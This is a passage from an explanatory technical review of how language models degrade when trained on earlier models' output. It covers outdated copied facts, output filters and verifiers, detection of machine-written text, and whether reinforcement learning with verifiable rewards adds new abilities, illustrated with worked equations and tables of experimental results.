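*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a related loss in statistical work that selects the most relevant variables before fitting a model to them. Its example is a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements. Selection based on synthetic labels can drop a relevant gene, and no later model fitted to the selected genes can recover the lost information. Accumulation helps if the relevant genes still rank highly under the pooled labels, but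 more data cannot correct a ranking that the labels have already reversed.

The main results therefore answer different questions:

| Source | What it measures | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues; Dey and Donoho | Average error relative to the first model | The original data, and the amount each generation adds |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Improvement from a larger training set | The synthetic share and the source's error |
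| Barzilai and Shamir | Whether a good first fit guarantees a good second one | Equal amounts of real and synthetic data |
| Khelifa and colleagues | Distance from the original distribution | The fresh fraction |
| Marchi and colleagues | Distance from a stable distribution, over all outputs | The ratio of human to synthetic data |
| Le | Rare words left in the corpus | The fresh fraction and the size of the corpus |

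The fraction of fresh text is useful for judging average error, but the absolute amount matters more for rare content. To have a 99% chance of including a word with frequency p, a developer needs about 4.6/p fresh tokens, or 46 million for a word that occurs once in ten million. That is nearly 5% of a billion-token corpus but less than 0.0005% of a ten-trillion-token one. Le's percentages come from corpora of 30,000 tokens, so they can't be applied directly to a commercial model. The 46 million figure is also a minimum, because a model may need many examples of a word before it learns to use it correctly.

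## Copied facts that have since changed

In most of the experiments so far, the facts themselves don't change, so copying can only lose or garble them. When the world changes, a lineage of models can also be wrong because it perfectly copied a fact that is now out of date. This happens to Rogers' copiers after each change in their environment.

### One equation for both failures

Le describes both failures with one equation. If qₜ is the share of facts that generation t gets right, then the next generation's share is

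qₜ₊₁ = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) qₜ

Here φ is the probability that fresh data alone supply the current fact. It can be much higher than the fresh fraction, f, because even a small amount of fresh text mentions the best-known facts. When fresh data don't supply the fact, the new model depends on its predecessor's output and gets the fact right only if the predecessor was right (qₜ), the fact survived copying (σ) and it has not changed since (1 − u).

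The share levels off at

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) σ (1 − u))

With u = 0, this is the formula that the previous section applied to Darwin's rare words.

Suppose φ = 0.3, σ = 0.8 and the first model is right about everything. If no facts change, the second model is right about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% of facts and the third about 0.3 + 0.56 × 0.86 = 78%. The share levels off at 0.3/0.44, or 68%. With u = 0.1, the second model is right about 80% and the third about 71%, and the share levels off at 0.3/0.496, or 60%.

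A second equation tracks the share of facts, zₜ, for which the lineage holds an answer that used to be true:

zₜ₊₁ = (1 − φ) σ (u qₜ + zₜ)

Right answers become outdated at rate u, and they stay in the lineage until copying loses them or fresh data replace them. In the example they level off at about 8% of all facts, which is exactly what the lineage lost in accuracy. The long-run results with φ = 0.3 are:

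| Copying fidelity (σ) | Rate of change (u) | Right | Outdated | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 68% | 0% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 81% | 19% | 0% |

Perfect copying makes the lineage more accurate, but it also more than doubles the share of outdated answers, because it preserves facts that are no longer true along with those that still are.

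### When only the text moves on

New text does not always make old text false. In one experiment, Le joined Darwin's and Melville's books and drew fresh text from a window of 3,000 sentences, which moved forward by a set amount each generation. When the window stood still, the trigram lineages with 30% fresh text had 81% of the rare words that an entirely fresh corpus would contain, compared with 70% when each generation got a completely new window. Keeping 80% of the rare words took about 30% fresh text with the still window and 45% with a new window each generation.

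The missing words were new. When the window changed completely, 56% of its rare words had not appeared in the window before, so the copied text could not contain them. Plain drift predicted the results to within one percentage point at every speed and fresh fraction. A chapter about harpoons adds words that a chapter about pigeons lacks, but doesn't contradict it.

OPT-125m was even less affected. On Wikipedia text with 30% fresh data, its lineages kept 70% of the current window's rare words whether or not the window moved. To test whether OPT's pretrained weights explained this, Le also moved the window in the lineages trained on research abstracts from 2023 to 2026, which are all newer than OPT. Replacing the whole window each generation lowered the probability of rare words by only about 4% in lineages that restarted from the pretrained weights, and raised it by about 9% in lineages that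 inherited their weights.

However, these tests measure vocabulary, so they would miss an outdated claim written in familiar words. For example, a model in 2026 could repeat a claim from a 2023 abstract about which translation system is best.

### When the facts change

To measure outdated claims directly, Le used the world of 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. Fresh text indicates where they live with 16 kinds of sentence, such as "X took the train back to Y". The 200 best-known people appear hundreds of times in each corpus, the next 800 a few times, and the remaining 1,000 about once. Between generations, each person moves to another city with probability u.

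Le trained OPT-125m lineages for ten generations at five rates of change, with 10%, 30% or 50% fresh text. Half of these lineages restarted from the pretrained weights every generation, and half inherited the previous generation's weights. There were 105 lineages in total, counting three runs of each combination and some lineages trained entirely on fresh text. Le then gave each model openings such as "X lives in" and took the city it rated most probable as its answer. An answer counted as outdated if the person had lived there in an earlier generation but no longer did.

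The table gives averages over generations 6 to 10 for lineages with 30% fresh text, with the entirely fresh lineages for comparison:

| Rate of change (u) | Restarted: right | Restarted: outdated | Inherited: right | Inherited: outdated | Entirely fresh: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
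| 0.4 | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

A restarted model learns people's cities only from its current training text, so it cannot recover the city of a person whom earlier text mentioned once but the current text leaves out. A model with inherited weights may still retain that city from several generations ago. When the facts never change, these retained cities are always correct and keep accumulating, which is how lineages with inherited weights overtook even those trained on entirely fresh text.

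Once people start to move, the same memory preserves their old addresses. Until fresh text mentions a person again, nothing corrects the old address, and the model can write it into the next generation's training text. With 10% fresh text and u = 0.4, models with inherited weights named a former city for 20% of people and the current one for 9%.

At every rate of change Le tried, inheriting weights still gave more right answers than restarting, though the advantage shrank by nearly two thirds between u = 0 and u = 0.4 in the table. The highest rate is extreme. If a new model came out every year, u = 0.25 would roughly describe an office whose holder changes every four years, and most people move house less often than that.

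Some of the outdated answers are probably coincidences. At u = 0.4, a person has had about three earlier homes by the eighth generation, so a wrong answer picked at random from the other 49 cities would be a former home about 6% of the time. Chance alone would then make about 3% of answers outdated in the entirely fresh lineages, where Le found at most 3%. It would account for about 5 of the 8 percentage points in the restarted lineages, but only about 4 of the 21 in the inherited ones. The evidence that models carry old facts forward is therefore much stronger for inherited weights.

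Le also tested whether the equations could predict these results. For the restarted lineages, he estimated φ and σ from the runs in which nobody moved, then used them with the known rate of change to predict the other runs. For people mentioned a few times per corpus, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for right answers and 1.5 for outdated ones. This is good evidence for the equations, because Le did not fit them to the runs he was predicting.

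Models hardly forgot the best-known people in the still world, so Le could not estimate φ and σ separately for them, and some of the equations' predictions were wrong by up to 70 percentage points. The equations also describe inherited weights poorly, because they assume that one model passes knowledge to the next only through text.

The entirely fresh lineages did not accumulate knowledge, which suggests that they restarted every generation. The study therefore seems to have no lineages with both inherited weights and entirely fresh text, so it is hard to tell how many outdated answers came from copied text and how many from memory alone.

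All these results come from one study of a small model in an invented world. In that world, each person has a single attribute, and every fact changes independently and at the same rate. Real facts are connected, so news that a company has moved its headquarters is also a clue about where its director now lives. A larger model might use such clues to correct some of what it had copied.

### Outdated answers in larger models

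Larger models also give outdated answers, though it can be hard to measure how often. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, had changed its conclusion. In 2011, for example, a Cochrane review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, Cochrane had concluded that the antibiotics may help, though perhaps only a little.

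Eight models gave the old verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers. But they had only three verdicts to choose from, so random guessing would have produced the old one about a third of the time.

The study's analysis of training data is more informative. Older reviews generally appeared more often than recent ones in the public training corpus of a model called OLMo 2, probably because people had had longer to cite and repeat them. When a new finding is published, copies of the old one therefore far outnumber it, and pretraining weights every copy equally.

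A model's confidence is little help in spotting such answers. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters on facts such as who coaches a team or leads a government. Standard checks of confidence and consistency were close to chance at identifying which facts had changed since the models' training. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity did much better. Given a changed fact and an unchanged one, it rated the changed fact as more likely to be outdated 80% to 93% of the time.

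The models had no information about events after their training, so the classifier presumably detects signs that a change was likely. That could still make checking more efficient. In a simulation where a system could look up only a fifth of the facts, using the classifier to choose them found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% when choosing by how often facts of each kind tend to change.

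None of these larger models belonged to a controlled lineage, so the results don't show how much of the problem comes from models copying each other. A model trained only on human writing would also give outdated answers once the facts had changed.

### Searching for the current answer

Web search greatly improves models' answers about facts that have changed. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training. With search, the models got 86% to 95% of their answers to direct questions right. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 23% right.

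Many of the remaining errors came from models that searched but did not read the pages they found. In August 2026, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results. Across all models, answers based only on the short previews in search results were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

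Harder questions might make models both skip pages and give wrong answers, so those rates alone don't prove that reading helps. Walters and colleagues tested this more directly by putting the right page in the prompt of Google's Gemma 4. The model then accepted none of 50 outdated claims about sport, compared with 14 when it had to find the page itself.

Search can also bring in outdated information, because an old page can match a question as well as a new one. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, found that search systems returned outdated documents more than half the time.

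Such pages can mislead even a model that would answer correctly without them. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models genuine but superseded advice on medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies. A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. In two smaller models, outdated documents overturned 30% and 37% of correct answers, rising to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the model to follow the document.

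Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found a much smaller effect. Adding outdated pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by only 6 percentage points, probably because their models always had the correct evidence too and could usually find it by choosing the newest page. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added newer pages that answered a slightly different question. It fell by 37 points in total when they also added false pages and hid where each page came from.

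Dates alone are an unreliable guide to whether advice still applies. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the advice changed. The models adjusted their answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. But someone has to notice that the old advice no longer applies and publish that fact before any model can use it.

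Such errors can do harm in elections. McQue reported for NPR in November 2026 that chatbots were giving American voters wrong information. The nonprofit behind one test published its figures in Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. These figures don't separate outdated facts from other errors or show that copying between models caused either.

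*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post analysis, found that ChatGPT had put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district. ChatGPT had copied the error from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated, so the text was probably machine-written. The site's owner has since corrected the page, so a chatbot that searches the web can now find the right district. A model trained on the old page could keep repeating the error until its developer retrains it.

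## Filters and verifiers that decide which outputs are copied

Developers rarely train a model on everything another model wrote. They often generate more text than they need, score it and keep the best-scoring part. The score acts as a rule about which outputs to copy, and Le matches such rules to strategies that animals and people use. Keeping the most typical text resembles conformist copying, keeping what people rate highly resembles copying successful individuals, and testing outputs against the world resembles critical learning.

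A filter can remove rare content much faster than drift does. If a developer discards a random half of the output, a rare word's expected frequency stays the same. If the filter instead keeps half of all passages but only 40% of those that contain the word, the word's expected frequency falls by a fifth every generation, to 11% of the original after ten. A larger corpus slows drift but not this decline.

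### Keeping the most typical text

In one of Le's experiments, each OPT-125m model generated 8,000 passages, and the next model trained on the 4,000 that its predecessor rated most probable. After ten generations without fresh text, the lineage retained 5% of its rare words, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half of the passages. The filtered lineage's generated text contained 267 different three-word sequences per thousand words, compared with 940 for the randomly selected lineage.

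Le also tried several filters on the trigram models, again without fresh text. Each filter kept about half of the output, and the table shows the results after 12 generations:

| Text kept | Darwin: rare words left | Darwin: perplexity multiplied by | *Moby-Dick*: rare words left | *Moby-Dick*: perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20% | 7.7 | 18% | 4.1 |
| A random half | 20% | 7.7 | 18% | 4.2 |
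| Most probable to the model itself | 24% | 7.9 | 21% | 4.6 |
| Most probable to a reference model | 2% | 11.2 | 1% | 4.9 |
| Most overlap with human word sequences | 3% | 107.5 | 2% | 34.7 |
| Most rare words | 56% | 12.3 | 44% | 7.3 |

Filtering by the trigram model's own probabilities made little difference. Le attributes this to the trigram model ranking whole passages less sharply than a transformer does. Filtering with the reference model did far more damage, even though that model had learned from a human-written part of the same book that the lineages never saw. Such a filter gives high scores to sentences made of common sequences, so the word "scrimshaw" lowers a sentence's score even when Melville would have used it.

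A filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them, but the models became worse at predicting human text than with no filter. The filter also kept the errors around the rare words, because a model's mistakes are improbable too and probability alone cannot separate an unusual true sentence from a garbled one.

Sampling settings filter single tokens by typicality. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared several settings over nine rounds of training on continuations of Wikipedia passages. The perplexity of SmolLM2, a small language model, rose from 13 to 15 with plain sampling, to 24 at a temperature of 0.9, and to 90 when it always chose the most probable token.

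With GPT-2, an older model, plain sampling did worse than a temperature of 0.9. It raised perplexity from 29 to 59, while the lower temperature raised it to 45. GPT-2's plain samples had become more varied than human writing but hardly resembled it, so many of the improbable tokens were probably mistakes. Lowering the temperature removed some of those mistakes but also cut the model's diversity score from 88 to 25. Filtering for typical text can therefore help a model that makes many errors, though it also reduces variety.

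Mixing in human text may also limit the harm. Le cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which selecting for overlap with human word sequences had little effect when synthetic and human tokens appeared in the same passages.

### Keeping what people prefer

People also filter outputs by choosing the ones they like. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge their favourite. The JourneyDB dataset contains only the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on outputs chosen this way.

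In their analysis, a user sees K outputs, and the probability of choosing output x is proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is a score for how much people like it. If K is large, the next model's distribution is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) exp(r(x)) / Eₜ[exp(r)]

where Eₜ is the average over the current model's outputs. After t rounds, each output's original probability has therefore grown in proportion to exp(t·r(x)).

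Suppose an image model answers requests for a butterfly with photographs, watercolours and cartoons, whose scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Given one photograph and one cartoon, 27% of users would still choose the photograph. Yet photographs almost disappear:

| Rounds of selection | Photographs | Watercolours | Cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 5 | 3% | 19% | 78% |
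| 10 | 0.03% | 2% | 98% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r), where r is an output's score, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Improvement therefore depends on differences in score, which disappear in the limit, when only the highest-scoring outputs remain. If people like several kinds of cartoon equally, those kinds keep their original proportions, although in practice drift would reduce this variety too.

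After t rounds, the distribution is the same as RLHF would produce with a weight of 1/t on its penalty for departing from the original model. Repeated selection by users can therefore act as increasingly strong preference tuning, even if no developer intends it.

Selecting outputs by score can narrow their range in unintended ways. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image model on small photographs of ten kinds of object, then repeatedly generated 50,000 images and selected 2,500. They scored each image by a classifier's confidence in whichever object it recognised. Over ten rounds, some kinds of object became much more common than others because the classifier was more confident about them. When two thirds of the training data in each round were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

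The theory guarantees that a model trained on such a mixture stays within a fixed distance of the original data if selected synthetic data make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs each selection chooses from. Selection can multiply any output's probability by at most K in one round, so below that share the growth cannot compound. With four pictures per request, the guarantee requires more than three quarters of the data to come from the original source. Models with less original data may still be stable, but the proof doesn't cover them.

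These results assume that people's tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which tastes change along with the model, and lists both drifting preferences and lost diversity as risks. The outcome also depends on whose tastes the score represents. Ferbach and colleagues mention a collection of image ratings whose raters, according to a warning in its documentation, were mostly Western, educated and from rich democracies.

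### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

A model's most probable answer is often not its best one. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was within 1% of the truth for 60% of matrices. The model's most probable candidate was that accurate for only 19%, so the developers needed another way to recognise the good answers.

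Feng and colleagues also worked out how reliable that recognition has to be. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the probability that the verifier keeps a right answer, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. For a simple classifier choosing between two labels, with unlimited data, they prove that the new model becomes perfectly accurate if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The new model learns the right rule if (1 − p)φ > pψ, where p is the fraction of generated answers that are wrong, and φ and ψ are the fractions of right and wrong answers that the verifier keeps. In other words, the verifier must keep more right answers than wrong ones. If it keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the new model learns the right rule as long as fewer than 75% of the generated answers are wrong. Without a verifier, that threshold is 50%. For example, when 70% of the answers are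 wrong, this verifier keeps 27 right answers and 21 wrong ones out of every hundred generated, and the new model learns the right rule. When 80% are wrong, it keeps 18 right and 24 wrong, and the new model learns exactly the opposite rule.

So a verifier can make many mistakes and still help, but the theorem's conditions are restrictive. In simulations with limited data, one weak verifier worked best with about 10,000 selected examples and worse with more. Even if most answers are right overall, most answers on some topics might be wrong. For example, a language model could be right about nearly all popes but name the wrong one in the weeks after a pope dies.

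In the eigenvalue experiment, Feng and colleagues used verifiers that kept every right answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. Without verification, a new model trained on ten million generated answers was less accurate than the model that produced them. Perfect verification nearly doubled accuracy.

The new models began to beat the generator when the threshold in the formula was about 0.65, so the verifier could let through roughly half of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues call this threshold close to the generator's error rate, but their accuracy figures put that rate at about 80%. The two-label formula would therefore have required a much stricter verifier. Wrong eigenvalues may outvote the right ones less easily because they can differ from each other, whereas wrong answers to a two-way question are all the same.

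In another test, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a large collection of professionally written news summaries and had it summarise all the articles. They then kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on these did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. However, this verifier depended on a lot of human work, because it needed a professional summary of every article.

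Using Llama-3 as the verifier worked about as well as choosing summaries at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Selecting the summaries that Llama-2 itself rated most probable worked better, and produced a model that beat the original. The threshold formula, adapted to word overlap, predicted this ranking. A verifier has to separate this particular generator's good outputs from its bad ones, which is a different skill from writing good outputs.

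Feng and colleagues found that Llama-2 could successfully select its own summaries, which seems to contradict Le's results, but the design of their experiment may explain the difference. They gave the model new human-written articles to summarise, and they suggest that it favoured examples that were easy to learn from. They also tested only one round and measured word overlap, so they could have missed a gradual loss of rare words.

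### Where the gains stop

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies many rounds of retraining on filtered synthetic data. The verifier has its own estimate of the truth. It accepts data points close enough to what that estimate predicts, rejects the rest, and gives no other feedback. Filtering makes the next model less sensitive to chance errors but also pulls it toward the verifier's estimate. In linear regression, the model eventually converges on that estimate if the number of accepted examples keeps growing.

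Suppose people's true average height is 170 cm, the first model's estimate is 167 and the verifier's is 171. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between model and verifier, the model reaches 168.95 after three rounds and 169.95 after six. It then passes the true average, reaching 170.6 after ten rounds and almost 171 after twenty. A developer who watched only the first six rounds would see steady improvement. A stricter verifier moves the model toward 171 faster, but doesn't change where it ends up.

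Yi and colleagues tested this with an image model that started with only 500 handwritten digits. They trained the verifier on up to 60,000 real digits, and in each of 40 rounds they kept the 10% of generated images it rated most realistic. They selected separately for each digit so that the easiest ones wouldn't crowd out the rest. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best model scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000 digits. The generator therefore gained much of the benefit of training on the larger set through the selection of its own images.

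With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped earlier or reversed. When Yi and colleagues trained SmolLM2 for 15 rounds on its best news summaries, again chosen by comparison with human ones, it also improved in the early rounds and then levelled off. A version without the filter stayed around its starting score.

The amount of accepted data also matters because small samples add new chance errors in every round. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered solutions to maths problems first improved and then got worse when developers generated the same number of solutions each round. Models generally maintained their performance better when that number grew. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid the need for rapid growth in sample size. It trains a filter to pull each new estimate back toward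 one based on examples labelled as good, so the result depends on those labels.

Yi and colleagues also assume that the truth stays fixed. When facts change, even a perfect verifier goes out of date unless someone updates it. If the question is who the pope is, a verifier using an answer key from March 2025 would reject "Leo" and accept "Francis", so every round of filtering would make the lineage more likely to give the old answer.

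### Keeping text that readers can use

Guo and colleagues tested a filter that checks whether text communicates clearly. In each generation of their LLaMA-2 lineages, they kept everything, a random 70% of passages, or the 70% that scored best on three tasks. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, did the scoring. The tasks measured whether it could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage was consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The results after ten generations were:

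| Measure | Original text or model | No filter | Random 70% | Best-scoring 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy at interpreting new sentences | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regularity of English verbs | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Discarding text at random made almost no difference, so the benefit came from choosing which passages to keep. The filtered lineage also kept a wider variety of sentence constructions, although its verbs still became somewhat more regular.

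To check whether the scorer simply gave higher scores to text that resembled its own, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family. Compositionality was almost the same, at 0.47. The correlation between a passage's score and its resemblance to the scorer's own writing was also low, at 0.23 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.11 for Flan-T5-XL. This is fairly good evidence that the filter selected for clarity rather than similarity to the scorer's style. But none of the filter's tasks checked facts, so a clear and consistent article could have passed even if it was false.

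### Detecting machine-written text

Another approach is to look for human text in a corpus of unknown origin. Drayson and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how likely each passage was to be machine-written, then used those estimates to sample their training data. This prevented collapse in lineages of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved the models when the mixture contained enough human text.

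Le suggests that the detector works like an anti-conformist, because it penalises features that models overuse. A simpler explanation is that the detector raises the fresh fraction. If 30% of a corpus is fresh human writing, and a detector keeps 90% of that but only 20% of the machine text, the fresh fraction rises to 66%. Such a filter preserves rare words without preserving as many of the model's errors, because many of the rare words it keeps come from people. It would have no such words to recover from a corpus without human text.

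Detectors can also discard the text they are meant to keep. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) screened whole corpora by their vocabulary, their rare word sequences and how much several language models disagreed about how predictable the text was. Legal, clinical and programming text can look artificial on these measures because it is naturally repetitive. A simple threshold flagged about four times as many clean corpora as intended, but better calibration brought the number close to the target.

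In a small fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from synthetic data, so they could not show that removing it helped. They did find that removing more text than was synthetic risked doing harm.

### Does the criterion have to draw on the world?

Le argues that the important difference between filters is whether they judge outputs by evidence from the world or by resemblance to existing text. This distinction explains why the typicality filters did so badly, but it needs some qualification.

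Filters that use information from outside the lineage can still remove variety if they don't test whether an unusual output is correct. This is true of the reference model in Le's experiment, which had learned from real human writing, and of users' choices of pictures. Contact with the world isn't always necessary either, since Guo and colleagues' scorer preserved linguistic structure without it.

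A more precise test, from Feng and colleagues, is how much more readily a filter keeps right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model correctly names Leo as pope 55% of the time and names Francis the other 45%. A reference model trained on older text scores sentences about Francis as more typical, so the filter keeps 60% of those and 40% of the sentences about Leo. Leo's share falls to 45% of the sentences kept, and the majority answer becomes wrong. Checking answers against a current source avoids this because it doesn't penalize an answer for being new.

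The evidence for this last point is still indirect. Le did not test filters that check correctness, and none of the filtering experiments here tracked facts that changed from one generation to the next.

When a copied answer fails, a critical learner finds the answer for itself, whereas most correctness filters only discard the failure. For about 40% of the matrices in the eigenvalue experiment, none of the 50 candidates was within 1% of the truth. Even a perfect verifier would have had nothing to keep for those matrices, so the hardest problems would have dropped out of the next model's training data.

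## Reinforcement learning as a source of new knowledge

A filter can only choose among outputs that a model has already produced. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also starts from the model's own outputs, but it updates the model after each round of checks and has it try again, so later attempts can succeed where earlier ones failed. RLVR is the stage of language model training closest to what Rogers' learners do when they try something and see whether it works.

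### One round of training

The usual algorithm, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training software then calculates each attempt's "advantage":

A = (r − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, r̄ is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. The software changes the model's weights to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The next group of attempts comes from the changed model.

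In reinforcement learning, pass-or-fail verdicts on a model's attempts can add information that isn't in any training text, because nobody needs to have written the solution down. They add it slowly, since each verdict carries at most one bit, and only about 0.14 bits on average if the model passes 2% of the time.

If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the verdicts, because the average reward is zero and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens most often on problems just beyond a model's ability, where it has most to learn. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails all eight attempts in 85% of groups, and one that solves it 0.01% of the time does so in 99.9% of groups.

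### How a correct method can disappear

Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates in 20% of attempts, with a symmetry argument in 2%, and fails in the other 78%. Both methods always give the correct answer, so they earn the same reward. But the model produces the coordinate solution ten times as often, so training strengthens it ten times as fast.

In a simple model with one adjustable score for each method, 98% of all attempts use the coordinate solution by the time 99% of attempts pass. The share using the symmetry argument has fallen from 2% to 0.6%, even though that argument never failed. Larger groups of attempts would not prevent this loss because, unlike drift, it comes from the average effect of training rather than from chance.

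The loss matters when another problem can be solved only by symmetry. Researchers detect it by comparing pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, that problem counts toward pass@k with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Here is a made-up test with two problems, where training greatly improves the model on problem A and nearly removes its ability to solve problem B:

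| | Solves A | Solves B | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 49% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 50% | 51% |

Someone who asks once is much better off with the trained model. Someone who can check 256 answers is better off with the original.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems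 with 128 attempts. In another training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A model with 256 attempts at a problem may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming showed the same crossover, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. On the two competition problems they checked, the original model would probably have written the trained model's solutions too. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and adds no fundamentally new ones.

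Longer and more varied training gave a different result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. On some puzzles, the starting model failed every attempt and the trained model almost always succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some tasks it already did well, extra training barely increased or even reduced the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

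A controlled experiment helps explain when reinforcement learning produces new abilities. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented thousands of biographies and asked questions that combine a memorised fact with one given in the prompt, such as what the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor does for a living. A model trained on worked examples of such questions got 90% right when the test followed familiar patterns, but 18% when it involved kinds of relationship absent from the training questions. Reinforcement learning then barely improved its results. A model that instead practised recalling facts and reading facts separately started out worse on familiar patterns, at 35%, but improved greatly with reinforcement learning and did much better on the unfamiliar ones.

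*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that RLVR creates new abilities by improving steps the model can already do. Making each step more reliable can let a model produce proofs that nobody would have seen from it before. If a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 55 million attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 61% of attempts.

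The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. Pass@256 can't distinguish a proof that the original model would write once in 55 million attempts from one it could never write. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports success on spatial tasks that the original model effectively never solved, however many times it tried. The learned skill also carried over to unfamiliar kinds of map. These results are hard to describe as sharpening, though Yue and colleagues had found only sharpening in a different set of visual problems.

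Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether reinforcement learning gives models new knowledge. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training tasks and still fall back on a brittle one on other tasks.

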